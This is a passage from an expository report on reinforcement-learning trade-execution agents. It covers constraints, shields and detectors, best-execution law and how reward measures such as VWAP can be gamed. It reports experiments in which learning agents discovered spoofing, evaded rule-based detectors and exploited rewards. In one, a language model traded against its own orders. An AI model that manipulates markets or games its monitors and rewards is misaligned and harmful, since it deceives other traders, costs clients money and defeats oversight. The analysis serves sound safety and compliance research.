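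### Constraining the optimisation

A designer who doesn't know the right penalty can specify how many violations are acceptable and let training find the penalty. The constrained problem is

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J(π) is the expected total reward, as before, J_C(π) is the expected number of violations per client order, and d is the limit. The usual method turns this into a problem without a separate constraint, given here in the form used by *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026):

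max over π, min over λ ≥ 0 of J(π) − λ[J_C(π) − d]

The number λ is called a Lagrange multiplier. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current λ and adjusting λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η[J_C(π) − d])

Suppose the limit is 0.01 violations per order, the current policy averages 0.03 and the step size η is 500 dollars. The penalty then rises by 10 dollars. It keeps rising until the violation rate falls to the limit, and it falls if the rate drops below the limit.

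The two problems have the same solution under certain assumptions (*Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2026), but training may not settle on it. If every violation saves 80 dollars, the agent always violates the constraint when λ is 79 and never does when λ is 81, so small changes in λ can make the policy swing back and forth. *Constrained Policy Optimization for Provably Fair Order Matching* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports such swings in a learned system that matches orders at an exchange. Standard multiplier methods needed more than 145 training steps to recover from a violation, while the paper's own method, which tightens the limit in advance, needed five. That method reached 95.9 per cent of the unconstrained system's throughput but still broke a constraint 2.5 per cent of the time.

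Even a perfect solution only guarantees that violations stay within the limit on average. If one order in a hundred meets a thin market, an agent can satisfy a limit of 0.01 violations per order by breaking the rule once on each of those orders and never on the rest. A trained policy may exceed the limit even on average. In simulated control tasks, *Learning When to Act* (2026) found violation rates of 7.95 per cent for a pendulum and 35.40 per cent for a quadrotor under a multiplier method, and no violations when a program overrode the agent's unsafe actions.

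### Checking each action before it is sent

Such a program is called a shield. It rejects an unsafe action or replaces it with a safe one, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Nandi and colleagues compare their shield to the pre-trade controls that US brokers must already have under SEC Rule 15c3-5.

Borjigin and He (2025), in *Safe and Compliant Cross-Market Trade Execution via Constrained RL and Zero-Knowledge Audits*, built a shield for an execution agent that sells on several venues. The agent may not exceed a set share of each venue's volume (for example, 10 per cent) or offer shares at more than a set percentage below the best bid (for example, 0.5 per cent). Under a 10 per cent cap, if the agent proposes to sell 1,500 shares when recent volume was 10,000, the shield sends an order for 1,000. Borjigin and He report no violations in a simulated market and a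 lower shortfall than TWAP or VWAP.

A shield guarantees that every order satisfies the rule as written, but the rule may be the wrong one. The program that sold 75,000 futures contracts on 6 May 2010 traded at 9 per cent of volume, so it would have complied with a 10 per cent limit. A price limit relative to the current bid might not have helped either, because ten sales that each stay within the limit but lower the best bid by 0.5 per cent together reduce the price by almost 5 per cent.

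Borjigin and He have no rule against spoofing, but their agent only sells, so it could hardly spoof. A shield against spoofing would be much harder to build, because whether a bid is misleading depends on what the agent later does with it. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates the risk of every action from a model of the environment, but its environments are small grid worlds where the agent has to avoid lava or an opponent, and nobody has a comparable model of an exchange.

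Shields also complicate training. If the agent proposes an order for 5,000 shares and the shield sends 1,000, the result comes from the 1,000-share order, so the textbook approach is to train the critic on the executed action. Borjigin and He also penalise the original proposal. Without that penalty, an agent could learn to propose oversized orders and depend on the shield to reduce them, which would be dangerous if someone switched the shield off.

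### A comparison on one task

*Internalizing Investment Mandates* (Yıldız, Chatterji and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these methods on portfolio management. The agents divide money among ten funds every day under six rules, such as a maximum share in equities. The limits depend on whether a statistical model classifies the market as rising, falling or in crisis. The agents were trained on data up to 2020 and tested on data from January 2021 to May 2026.

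One agent had no incentive to follow the rules, and a second lost reward for breaking them. A third had a "safety loss", a separate term in the training objective that pushes the policy towards portfolios that comply. For comparison, a simple program with no learning started from equal portfolio weights and adjusted them every day to fit within the limits.

| Method | Days in breach | Crisis days in breach | Total return |
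|---|---|---|---|
| Learning, no incentive to comply | 97.9% | 98.1% | 92.2% |
| Learning, reward penalty | 33.4% | 56.5% | 58.7% |
| Learning, safety loss | 4.8% | 25.2% | 39.8% |
| No learning, limits enforced daily | 0% | 0% | 58.1% |

Tuning may partly explain the gap between the reward penalty and the safety loss. Yıldız and colleagues report results for six weights of the safety loss but only one size of penalty, and 22.9 per cent of days were still in breach at the lowest safety-loss weight.

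The crisis figures are more important for an execution agent. Both trained methods failed most often in crises, when the rules mattered most, and delay in recognising a crisis explained only about a third of the safety-loss agent's failures there. An average can hide this completely. A portfolio with fixed equal weights broke the rules on 7.2 per cent of all days, which would satisfy a limit of 10 per cent, but it broke them on every crisis day in the test.

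The 4.8 per cent also applies only with exploration switched off. A firm that let such an agent keep exploring in live trading would see more violations, because exploration adds random variation to the agent's actions.

These rules are unusually convenient because a program can check them exactly from the portfolio the agent has chosen, and the study assumes that the agent's trades don't move prices. Spoofing can't be identified from the portfolio alone, and it works by moving prices.

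### An agent that learned to spoof

Byrd designed his 2022 experiments for a rule that no single order can break. His simulated market has 500 traders who bid and offer at random around a private valuation and 500 value traders who buy below their own estimate of value and sell above it. Ten fast traders predict short-term price moves from the order book. The experimental agent is much faster than any of them. Its messages reach the exchange in 33 nanoseconds, while those of the ten fast traders take at least 21 microseconds.

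Byrd first wrote a spoofing program by hand and used its orders to train the detector described in the previous section. The detector takes a trader's last 20 messages and produces a score, Θ, between 0 and 1. The version he chose uses only whether each message placed or cancelled an order and whether that order was to buy or sell, not the order's price or size.

Byrd then replaced the spoofing program with a Q-learning agent, an early and simple design that stores its estimates in a table and describes the market through a few yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the agent holds shares or has unfilled orders. The agent can buy at once, post a bid slightly below the market, renew that bid, cancel, sell its holding, or do nothing. The reward is the profit on each completed position minus a small cost for every message, with no term for spoofing. Each agent trained for ten simulated days and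 traded for ten more, and he repeated this ten times.

The unrestricted agent learned to spoof, but a version that could only buy immediately, sell or wait did not. Byrd then tried two ways of using the detector to guide an agent with all six actions.

Reward shaping reduces the reward for a profitable position according to the score of the latest 20 messages, a₀ to a₁₉:

r′ = r × [1 − Θ(a₀, …, a₁₉)]

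A profit of 1,000 dollars with a score of 0.8 therefore counts as 200.

Action reranking applies the detector before the agent acts. The program adds each possible action to the recent messages, scores the result and lowers the probability of suspicious actions:

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)[1 − Θ(a, a₀, …, a₁₈)]) / Σⱼ exp(Q(s, j)[1 − Θ(j, a₀, …, a₁₈)])

The sum runs over all available actions j. Suppose there are two actions, with Q values of 2 and 1. Without guidance, the agent chooses the action with the higher Q value 73 per cent of the time. If that action has a score of 0.9 and the other a score of 0, the probability of choosing it falls to 31 per cent.

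The table gives Byrd's average results in dollars per simulated day, including those of two fixed policies that he wrote for comparison.

| Agent | Detector score | Agent's profit | Order-book traders | Fastest order-book trader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed honest policy | 0.000 | 517 | −1,654 | 1,985 |
| Learning, unable to bid or cancel | 0.000 | 405 | −1,776 | 2,123 |
| Fixed spoofing policy | 0.842 | 48,627 | −158,853 | −14,827 |
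| Learning, unrestricted | 0.755 | 61,764 | −756,587 | −214,718 |
| Learning, action reranking | 0.043 | 21,871 | −83,964 | −12,070 |
| Learning, reward shaping | 0.072 | 19,987 | −86,130 | −10,882 |

Byrd's experiment is good evidence that an agent rewarded only for profit can discover spoofing in a simulated market. Byrd supplied part of the method by fixing the size of the bids at between 750 and 2,500 shares and giving the agent a single action that renews a bid when the market moves. But the agent had to learn for itself that posting those bids while holding shares was profitable.

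*From Single to Multi-Agent AI Traders* (Warlick, 2024), a student project that Byrd supervised, replaced the table with a neural network. Its agent also learned to spoof when it could place and cancel limit orders, though it often learned to profit without spoofing.

### Whether the guidance removed spoofing

Byrd concludes that the guided agents earned high profits without learning to spoof, but he defines spoofing as a high detector score. Because he used the same detector to guide and evaluate the agents, a low score shows only that they learned to avoid the behaviour it detects.

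The other columns are less reassuring. The guided agents earned about forty times as much as the honest policy. Order-book traders lost about $84,000 a day to the reranked agent, compared with about $1,700 under the honest policy. The fastest of these traders made money when the agent was honest and lost more than $10,000 a day to each guided agent. That loss is a weaker sign of spoofing, because the same trader made money against the unrestricted agent when its bids were for 1,000 shares or fewer.

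The behaviour that the detector still flagged probably doesn't account for the guided agents' profits. The reranked agent's average score is about 6 per cent of the unrestricted agent's. If profit from flagged behaviour fell in the same proportion, that behaviour would have earned the reranked agent about 3,500 dollars a day, and the remaining 18,000 dollars or so would have come from trading that the detector classified as normal.

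Some of that trading may have been honest. The guided agents could buy more cheaply by posting bids below the market, but neither honest agent in the table posted such bids. The fortyfold difference therefore combines the benefit of ordinary bidding with any benefit from misleading other traders. Separating the two would have required an honest agent that also posted bids.

Another useful test would hide the guided agent's bids from the order-book traders but still let others trade against them. This should remove any profit from influencing the order-book traders and leave any profit from buying at low prices. A fall in profit would still not prove manipulation, because honest trading can also gain from the way prices respond to displayed orders. When Nandi and colleagues compared simulated markets with and without that response, an honest, patient market maker gained more from it than the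 manipulative schedules they had found at that point.

There is also some evidence that the guidance changed what the agent did. The unrestricted agent occasionally had catastrophic losses, which Byrd attributes to misleading bids that traded by accident, while the guided agents had no such losses.

It is difficult to say how much the guidance reduced profits or harm, because Byrd's paper does not specify the bid size for the guided agents. The 61,764 dollars in his comparison are for bids of 2,500 shares, while the score of 0.755 is an average over all the sizes he tested. The unrestricted agent earned 120,997 dollars with bids of 1,500 shares but 23,644 with bids of 750. Depending on the guided agents' bid size, reranking reduced the agent's profit by 7 to 82 per cent. The order-book traders' losses fell by 89 per cent if the guided agent used the largest bids, but by 29 per cent if it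 used the smallest.

Under the formulas, reward shaping makes spoofing less profitable but never turns a profit into a loss. With its average score, the fixed spoofing policy would keep about 16 per cent of its reward, or 7,700 dollars a day, which is still fifteen times the honest policy's profit. The score would have to exceed about 0.99 for the honest policy to earn more. Scores may well be higher than average when the agent closes a position, so the real incentive to spoof could be weaker than this.

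Reranking never forbids an action either. In the example with two actions, even a score of 1 leaves the suspicious action with a 27 per cent chance. The formula also favours suspicious actions when Q values are negative, because multiplying a negative number by a factor close to zero raises it. If the two values are −2 and −1 and the action valued at −2 has a score of 0.9, its probability rises from 27 to 69 per cent. Subtracting a penalty from Q would avoid this reversal.

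### Optimising against an imperfect detector

Byrd's detector missed only one of about 16,900 spoofing sequences in its test, but those sequences came from programs he had written by hand. That accuracy may not hold against a learning agent, which tries many different sequences and repeats the ones that earn the most reward. If the detector gives some profitable manipulation a low score, training will reinforce it, however rare it was in the test data.

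Many such sequences could exist. Each message that the detector reads has four possible forms, so 20 messages can form 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, different sequences, whereas Byrd had 2.6 million examples. Most of the possible sequences would make no sense as trading, but the detector's accuracy on his examples is weak evidence of its accuracy on the rest.

Nandi and colleagues wrote rules to flag suspicious orders in a simulated market, then had a search program look for order schedules that profited from moving the price without raising an alert. It found 24 schedules, none of which triggered a rule in 2,400 test sessions. A separate learned detector flagged all 2,400 sessions, so grading the schedules by the rules alone would have shown no violations.

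These schedules lost money overall because the trader paid the spread on its market orders and recovered only part of that cost by moving the price. That offers little reassurance about execution agents, which have to trade anyway and are rewarded for lowering their costs.

Evading a detector can make manipulation less effective. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that the spoofer in Wang and Wellman's study became less effective as it adapted to a series of improved detectors. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025), which Byrd co-wrote, describes the same experiment more optimistically, saying that the spoofer eventually had to become an honest market maker.

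Nandi and colleagues' results are mixed on this point. When they replayed the schedules on more volatile recorded prices without any pre-trade checks, the rules flagged 16 to 23 of 30 sessions. Searching for new schedules on such prices reduced this to three or four. In one setting the new schedules gained about 70 per cent less than the old ones, but in another they gained almost as much.

### Several detectors, with one kept back

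Byrd recommends guiding agents with several detectors. If three detectors each miss 10 per cent of spoofing and their errors are independent, all three miss only 0.1 per cent. If the detectors learned from the same hand-written spoofers, they may all miss the same 10 per cent. Training them on different data and giving them different inputs therefore helps. One such input is order size, which Byrd's final detector did not use.

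Combining detectors also produces more false alarms. In Nandi and colleagues' tests, the learned detector flagged 15 of 100 sessions by a large, honest market maker, and combining it with the rules and a third detector raised the number to 23.

The designer should keep one detector for evaluation and never use it in training, however many others guide the agent. This detector also loses its value if the designer consults it too often. Suppose it catches a spoofing agent 90 per cent of the time, and a firm trains 20 versions that all spoof in different ways. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent. If the firm deploys whichever version passes, it has optimised against the evaluation detector, even though that detector was never part of any reward.

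The evaluation must also measure behaviour that the agent's other controls don't already prevent. In one of Nandi and colleagues' tests, a pre-trade check limited displayed orders to twice the depth of the market, while a detector's threshold was three times the depth. No agent could trigger that detector, so the absence of alerts was not evidence of good behaviour. They saw the same effect with language models acting as traders. Claude Sonnet 5.5 traded with its own orders in 10 of 30 sessions without pre-trade checks and in none with them, because the checks rejected every order that would have done so.

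*The Agentic Regulator* proposes detectors beside each agent, across the whole firm, and outside the firm with an auditor or regulator, to catch manipulation divided among several agents. Warlick points out that checking every combination of connections quickly becomes impractical. A firm with 10 connections to an exchange has 1,023 possible groups to check, and one with 30 has more than a billion.

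### Penalties on cancellation

A small penalty on cancellations is not enough to prevent spoofing when spoofing is very profitable, even though spoofers cancel most of their large orders. Byrd's reward included a penalty for every message, and the unrestricted agent still spoofed.

A larger charge also affects honest agents. In the order logs compared in the previous section, the trader who placed misleading bids cancelled 1,188 of them, and the honest buyer cancelled 1,080 of its own. Suppose the misleading bids earned one extra cent on each of the 24,000 units sold, or 240 dollars. A charge of just over 20 cents per cancellation would make them unprofitable, but it would also reduce the honest buyer's reward by about 218 dollars, or 0.36 cents for each unit bought.

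This penalty exists only in the training reward, so it costs the client money only when the agent changes its behaviour to avoid it, either by leaving bids in place when the market moves or by sending market orders and paying the spread.

The trade-off is worst in thin markets, where Gu and colleagues found that spoofing was most profitable. If misleading bids earned 25 cents a unit there, the penalty would have to be about five dollars. An honest agent might be bidding for 500 shares when other buyers withdraw. If they are withdrawing because of bad news, the price will fall by 10 cents, and buying just before the fall would lose 50 dollars. With a five-dollar penalty, the agent would benefit from cancelling only if it put the chance of that loss above 10 per cent, so it would leave the client exposed to smaller risks.

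Blocking new orders after too many cancellations has a similar problem. Nandi and colleagues tested a limit that applies when an account has cancelled more than 90 per cent of its recent orders. The large market maker lost about 9 per cent of its volume, while two simple execution programs lost almost none. An execution agent that reprices as often as the honest buyer would be at the threshold. If it cancelled a few more bids while the market was thinning, it could not replace them, and the market would lose another genuine buyer.

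Limits based on market depth also tighten when liquidity falls. If an agent may display twice as much as other traders do at the best price, its limit falls from 20 lots to 6 when their orders shrink from 10 lots to 3. Halving the multiple can leave more of an order unfilled even when depth is constant. In Nandi and colleagues' simulation, reducing it from two to one cut the share of the order that one execution program completed by about 20 percentage points.

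A narrower penalty would apply only when an agent cancels a large order soon after trading on the opposite side. It would never apply to an agent that only buys or only sells, however often that agent repriced its orders, but it would apply to the spoofer in the thought experiment in every successful round. It would miss cases where Cartea and colleagues' agent gains because its large bid is filled, and it would have to apply across all the agents that share a reward.

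## What the reward measures and what the client is owed

An agent can obey every trading rule and still serve its client badly. Brokers owe their clients a duty called best execution, and an agent's reward measures only part of what that duty requires.

### The duty in law

In the EU, Article 27 of MiFID II, the main law on investment firms, requires a firm to take "all sufficient steps" to obtain the best possible result for its clients. The article, in the text published as *Authorisation and Operating Conditions for Investment Firms*, lists the factors as price, costs, speed, likelihood of execution and settlement, the order's size and nature, and any other relevant consideration. For retail clients, the total price including costs determines the best result. For professional clients, the firm can weigh the factors more freely, though the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation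 (EU) 2017/565* (2016) requires it to consider the client's characteristics. *Directive (EU) 2024/790* (2024) changed other parts of Article 27 but not this duty. The FCA imposes the same duty in the UK in almost the same words.

In the United States, FINRA's *5310. Best Execution and Interpositioning* requires brokers to use "reasonable diligence" to find the best market, so that the client's price is "as favorable as possible under prevailing market conditions". Brokers must be especially diligent with securities that have few quotations, which are also the securities in which an agent is most likely to encounter a liquidity gap.

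Both duties concern the broker's conduct as well as the price. The price alone doesn't show whether the broker was careful, because it also depends on market movements outside the broker's control. A reward measures only the results that the designer has quantified.

| What the reward measures | Closest factor in the duty | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Average price against arrival | Price | Shares the agent never bought; rare large losses |
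| Average price against VWAP | Price | The agent's own effect on market prices |
| Average price against the close | Price | The agent's influence on the close |
| Variance of the cost | The client's needs and expectations | Whether the surprises were good or bad |
| Completion by a deadline | Speed, likelihood of execution | The cost of forcing the last trades |

A client may choose the benchmark, and the firm must follow the client's specific instructions. But under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026), only the part of the order that the client specified counts as an instruction, and the firm owes its ordinary duty for the rest. A client who asks for VWAP has therefore not agreed to every way of achieving it. These rules apply from 12 February 2028, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ Commission Delegated Regulation on firms order execution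 policies* (2026).

### A perfect score against VWAP

VWAP orders are among the most common instructions from financial institutions, according to Genet and Inzirillo's *LEMs* (2025). A good reason to use VWAP as a reward too is that, unlike shortfall, it does not penalize the agent when news raises the price for everyone. This makes the reward less noisy, so the agent can learn from fewer orders.

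Slippage against the volume-weighted average price (VWAP) can hide the agent's effect on the price when the agent is a large part of the market. Suppose a client wants 60,000 shares of a thinly traded company at an arrival price of 10.00 dollars, and the agent's purchases steadily drive the price up. By the end, 100,000 shares have traded, including the agent's 60,000. The agent's average price and the market's VWAP are both 10.10 dollars, so slippage is zero, but the client has paid 6,000 dollars more than the shares would have cost at the arrival price.

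If w is the agent's share of the volume, the market's VWAP is w × (agent's average) + (1 − w) × (others' average). Subtracting this from the agent's average gives

slippage = (1 − w) × (agent's average − others' average)

The formula omits the arrival price. With w at 0.6, even a cost borne by the client alone counts for only 40 per cent of its size. The table shows what happens if the agent also opens a liquidity gap that adds five cents to someone's average price.

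| Who pays for the gap | Agent's average | Others' average | VWAP | Cost against VWAP | Cost against arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gap | 10.10 | 10.10 | 10.10 | 0 | 6,000 |
| Everyone | 10.15 | 10.15 | 10.15 | 0 | 9,000 |
| Only the client | 10.15 | 10.10 | 10.13 | 1,200 | 9,000 |
| Only the others | 10.10 | 10.15 | 10.12 | −1,200 | 6,000 |

In the second row, the agent empties the order book partway through its buying, and everyone pays more afterwards. The client loses another 3,000 dollars, but the reward does not change, so training gives the agent no reason to avoid the gap. In the last row, the agent opens the gap with its final purchase, and others trade at the higher prices. The agent appears to save 1,200 dollars, although the client pays no less.

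*Optimal VWAP execution under transient price impact* (2019) points out that a trader's own volume can be a significant part of the benchmark, especially over short periods, and gives a formula that includes it. Leaving that volume out of the benchmark would not solve the problem. The third row would show the full 3,000-dollar loss, but the second row would still show zero, because the agent has raised the prices that others pay. The false saving in the last row would grow to 3,000 dollars.

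An agent can also get a perfect score without considering the price. *VWAP Execution as an Optimal Strategy* (2014) shows that a trader who always trades in proportion to market volume has zero slippage. The program that sold 75,000 futures on 6 May 2010 followed nearly this rule, so a VWAP reward would have given it a good score during the crash. The reward in *An Adaptive Dual-level Reinforcement Learning Approach for Optimal Trade Execution* (2023) compares the size of each child order with the size needed to track VWAP, and this comparison does not include the price paid.

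Regulators' measures could have the same weakness. The EU's 2026 rules require firms to limit how far clients' prices may deviate from reference data on market prices. An agent responsible for 60 per cent of the trading may stay close to those prices because its own trades produced most of them.

In July, FINRA asked in *Regulatory Notice 26-15* (2026) whether VWAP or TWAP would be suitable benchmarks for execution quality. It also asked whether brokers should have a safe harbour, meaning automatic compliance, for large orders that meet a specified benchmark. If FINRA created a safe harbour for VWAP without limiting the broker's share of volume, the 60,000-share purchase would qualify.

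Angel (2026), in *Modernizing FINRA's Best Execution Guidance*, a comment on the notice, favours a benchmark based on the best effective quotes. This benchmark suits a small order, but every child order of a large one could meet it while the order's own purchases pushed the best ask from 10.00 to 10.20.

A shortfall reward does include the 6,000 dollars. A designer could reduce its noise by subtracting the movement of a broad share index over the same period, since buying one small company's shares hardly moves the index. News about the company would still add noise.

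### Rare losses and unfinished orders

A reward based on average shortfall has a different weakness. Suppose one agent buys steadily and every order costs 1,000 dollars. A second agent waits for cheap offers. Out of every hundred orders, 99 cost it 500 dollars each, but during the other one the offers disappear and the order costs 40,000 dollars.

| Cost per order, in dollars | Steady agent | Patient agent |
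|---|---|---|
| Average | 1,000 | 895 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 3,930 |
| Average of the worst 5 per cent | 1,000 | 8,400 |

Training on average cost favours the patient agent. That may suit a fund that sends thousands of orders a year, but a client with a single large order might pay 105 dollars to avoid a one per cent chance of losing 40,000. The EU's monitoring rules might not expose the problem either. They let firms set the minimum percentage of volume that must meet the reference prices, and the patient agent could easily pass if that minimum were 95 per cent.

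A mean-variance objective adds a charge for unpredictability:

minimise E[C] + λ Var(C)

where C is the cost of an order and λ sets how much the client dislikes variation. In this example, any λ above about 0.000007 per dollar favours the steady agent. The client usually pays for the lower variance through faster trading. As *Two Kinds of Learning Algorithms for Continuous-Time VWAP Targeting Execution* (2024) explains, trading over a longer period has less impact but makes the price less certain.

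Variance also treats good and bad surprises alike. If the unusual order had cost 39,500 dollars less than the others instead of 39,500 more, the variance would have been the same. Variance is awkward to train on too, because the variance of a whole order's cost is not the sum of the variances at each step.

A tail-loss objective looks only at the worst outcomes:

minimise (1 − b) E[C] + b × (average cost of the worst 5 per cent of orders)

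A weight b of 1.4 per cent is enough to favour the steady agent here. This objective does not penalise lucky orders, but it makes poor use of data, since only 500 of 10,000 simulated orders inform the second term. If the simulator never produces a market where sellers vanish, the agent learns nothing about such markets. With a high weight, the agent may also pay too much on ordinary orders to limit costs on the worst ones.

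An agent can sometimes reduce risk without a separate penalty for it. Hafsi and Vittori report that their agent, trained on implementation shortfall, beat their benchmarks on both average cost and variance in several simulated markets. It traded more early in the order, which left fewer shares exposed to later price moves. Such a reward does not guarantee this result, and variance would not have distinguished a few very large shortfalls from many small ones.

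The average can omit unfinished orders. Suppose an agent has 10,000 shares to buy at an arrival price of 50.00. It waits at the best bid and buys 4,000 at 50.00 before the price rises to 50.50. Its average price equals the arrival price, so the shortfall on completed trades is zero. The client still needs 6,000 shares, which now cost 3,000 dollars more. In guidance on order routing, FINRA suggests that brokers include fill rates when they assess orders that cannot trade immediately.

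Many designers force the agent to finish the order, as *An Adaptive Dual-level Reinforcement Learning Approach* does by trading whatever remains at the last step. In a thin market, that last trade may open a price gap. Designers can instead subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each unfilled share. If the penalty is 20 cents a share, the agent stops when finishing would cost more than 20 cents a share above the arrival price, so the penalty should reflect how much the client needs the shares.

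### A market maker that expects the order

A reward can also miss the cost of being predictable. An agent trained to track VWAP or TWAP follows a schedule that other traders may recognise, and if they expect more buying, they can buy first or raise their prices. If the traders in its simulator don't learn, the agent will not learn to avoid this.

Jafree, Jain and Firoozye (2025), in *When AI Trading Agents Compete*, gave a learning market maker the best possible chance to exploit such an order. They simulated the market as a Hawkes process, in which each order makes further orders more likely, so prices respond to the agents' trades. A simple TWAP program buys or sells about one unit a second, while the rest of the market trades 22. The market maker learns by proximal policy optimisation and receives a signal showing whether the program is absent, buying or selling.

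In each test, the market maker traded for 300 seconds and the TWAP program started halfway through. Jafree and colleagues ran 20 tests with a buying program and 20 with a selling one. They measured the market maker's performance by its Sharpe ratio, which is average profit divided by its variability. The annualized ratio rose from 39.63 to 150.43 after the buying program started, and fell from 38.18 to −4.96 after the selling program started.

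The program's buying pushed the price up and its selling pushed it down, but the market maker bet on a rising price in both cases. At the stage of training used for the tests, it typically held six units when the program was buying and four when the program was selling. An earlier version with no signal about the program also did much better against buy orders (58.74) than against sell orders (4.44). The new market maker may have learned to profit from the upward drift of a large purchase, but the results do not show that it made good use of the signal about the program's direction.

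The client's costs went the other way. The table gives the TWAP program's slippage from the arrival price in basis points.

| Test | Buying | Selling |
|---|---|---|
| No learning market maker | 7.05 | 10.36 |
| Market maker told of the order | 0.24 | 2.31 |
| Market maker not told, much smaller order | −1.04 | 1.63 |

The client therefore paid less when the market maker knew about the order than when there was no market maker. Jafree and colleagues suggest that the market maker may have learned to stabilise prices. Part of the difference probably arises because the program traded for 300 seconds in the first test but apparently for only 150 in the second. They found that impact grows with the square root of the quantity traded, so halving the quantity would reduce the figures in the first row to about 5.0 and 7.3. Adding a market maker also gives the program somebody else to trade with,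 whether or not the market maker knows about the order.

Measuring the cost of being predictable would require comparing informed and uninformed market makers on the same order. The closest available comparison is between the second and last rows. Slippage is lower in the last row by 1.28 basis points for purchases and 0.68 for sales, but the order in the last row was for only eight units in a much quieter market. The difference could therefore have other causes, and the cost of predictability to the client is still unknown. The study does show that a market maker can profit during a large purchase without making it more expensive than it would be with no market maker.

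### Whose costs count

Including a broker's income in the reward can hurt the client. Suppose an agent can buy 10,000 shares at 50.020 on a venue that pays the broker 0.3 cents a share, or at 50.018 on one that pays nothing. If the reward includes the payment, the first venue looks better, at a net price of 50.017. The client pays 20 dollars more so that the broker can earn 30. FINRA does not allow brokers to count such inducements when they assess the quality of a market, and the European Union has banned such payments for certain clients' orders. The simplest solution is to leave the broker's income out of the reward.

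The broker's contract can create a similar conflict. *Volume Weighted Average Price Optimal Execution* (2015) describes contracts in which the client pays an agreed benchmark price and the broker pays for the actual trades. If the benchmark is VWAP, the broker makes a real profit in the case shown in the last row of the earlier VWAP table. The client pays 10.12 a share, or 7,200 dollars above arrival, and the broker keeps 1,200 dollars of that. With an arrival-price contract the client pays 10.00 whatever the agent does, but the broker carries the risk and will presumably charge for it.

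Conflicts also arise between clients. Suppose clients A and B both want the 2,000 shares below the liquidity gap in the earlier example, where whoever buys second pays 370 dollars more. If they split the cheaper shares equally, both pay an average of 50.1075 dollars per share. The total is 200,430 dollars either way, so a reward based on total cost gives the agent no reason to prefer the fair outcome.

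A small difference between the clients could then determine whose orders go first. If A's orders are usually larger and A's agent moves the price more when it waits, the agent may learn to always serve A first. Total cost falls, but B never learns why its orders are expensive. Training on each client's cost separately would not prevent this if the agent still chose who went first. The broker can instead combine the orders and divide the fills in proportion to order size, using a rule that the agent cannot change.

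### Experiments on clients' orders

Exploration makes one client pay for information that mostly benefits others. Suppose a broker runs 100 exploratory orders that cost clients an average of 80 dollars per order, or 8,000 dollars in total. If the broker discovers a method that saves five dollars an order, clients as a group recover that money after 1,600 more orders. A client who trades every day may recover its share, but one who sells a family shareholding once gets nothing back.

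The case for exploring is strong when nobody knows which method is better. A broker who never experiments may keep using a bad method for years, at every client's expense. Simulators cannot fully replace live tests. *Time series experiments and causal estimands* (2017) analyses experiments in which a company chose at random how to execute its real trades. Across ten markets, the choice of method changed slippage by an estimated 1.108 basis points (p = 0.010). That is about 55 dollars on a 500,000-dollar order, a difference the company would have struggled to detect if traders had chosen the method for each order themselves.

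A company that experiments on its own trades bears the cost and keeps what it learns, whereas a broker's client has hired the broker to get the best result on this particular order. Choosing at random between two methods that look equally good costs the client nothing in expectation. But a learning agent often explores by taking an action it currently estimates to be worse, which is hard to reconcile with taking "all sufficient steps" for this client.

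Under Article 27, a firm must explain clearly how it will execute clients' orders and obtain their prior consent to its execution policy. A client would hardly learn from a general clause about "continuous improvement" that an agent may deliberately try an inferior trade. FINRA has raised a related concern about blanket clauses that give brokers discretion over when to trade retail clients' orders, and notes that the orders remain subject to best execution.

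Specific consent, compensation and a limit on the cost of each experiment would answer much of this objection. The broker could not calculate the exact compensation for each order, because nobody knows what the price would have been without the experiment, but it could give every participating client a discount equal to the expected cost. If the discount made the experiments unprofitable, that would suggest the broker had been relying on clients to subsidise them.

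### When a better price requires deception

Complying with the rules usually serves the client's interest, but not always. In the thought experiment about three order logs, misleading bids that raised the selling price by one cent would have gained the client 240 dollars. This would count as better execution against any price benchmark fixed before the trades, and an honest broker would look worse.

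On any sensible reading, best execution does not oblige a broker to break market abuse law for a better price. The FINRA rule refers to the best price under "prevailing market conditions", and a broker who creates false demand has changed those conditions. The client might also rather forgo 240 dollars than become involved in an investigation. But a reward based on price reflects neither the legal limits nor the client's preference, and measuring the client's price more accurately would only strengthen the incentive to deceive.

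The designer therefore has to impose compliance separately, through the penalties and restrictions already described, and accept that it will sometimes cost the client money. A client can agree to pay for an experiment but can't consent for the other traders a false bid misleads. Some of those traders may be buying for the same broker's other clients.

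## Testing, monitoring and changing an agent that learns

After a firm chooses a reward and a set of permitted actions, it still has to find out how the agent behaves. Regulators already require firms to test trading programs and monitor them in use. But the rules suit programs that change only when a programmer edits them, and a learning agent can change every night.

### What firms must already do

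According to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026), the EU's rules cover any program that decides anything about an order other than which venue it goes to. They therefore cover an execution agent that chooses an order's price or timing.

Most of the detailed duties are in a 2017 regulation, RTS 6. Before using an algorithm, a firm must test that it does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it still works in stressed markets. The firm then releases the algorithm under preset limits, for example on the value of its orders and the number of venues. Automatic checks must block orders with extreme prices or sizes before they reach the exchange. Staff must monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem, and have a kill function that cancels all outstanding orders at once. Every year the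 firm must assess and validate all these systems and controls.

The ban on unintended behaviour is hard to apply to reinforcement learning, because the designer leaves the method to the agent. A firm can test for unintended behaviour only if it has first written down what it intends. "Low shortfall" is not enough, since misleading bids can also lower the shortfall. The firm might instead specify that the agent should slow down when depth falls and cancel bids only to reprice them or because the order is complete.

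In the United States, the SEC's market access rule (Rule 15c3-5) requires brokers to block orders that exceed credit limits or look like errors, judged one at a time or over a short period. The rule doesn't prescribe how to test an algorithm. FINRA's Regulatory Notice 15-09, from 2015, is guidance that recommends practices for developing, testing and supervising algorithms.

The United Kingdom kept RTS 6 when it left the EU. The FCA's 2025 review of algorithmic trading controls covered firms that trade with their own money, so it offers only indirect evidence about brokers' execution agents.

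### Which updates count as a material change

On 26 February 2026, ESMA issued a non-binding briefing to help national regulators supervise algorithmic trading consistently. According to ESMA, the briefing's topics include pre-trade controls, testing, governance and outsourcing, and a section on AI outlines considerations for supervisors assessing new risks.

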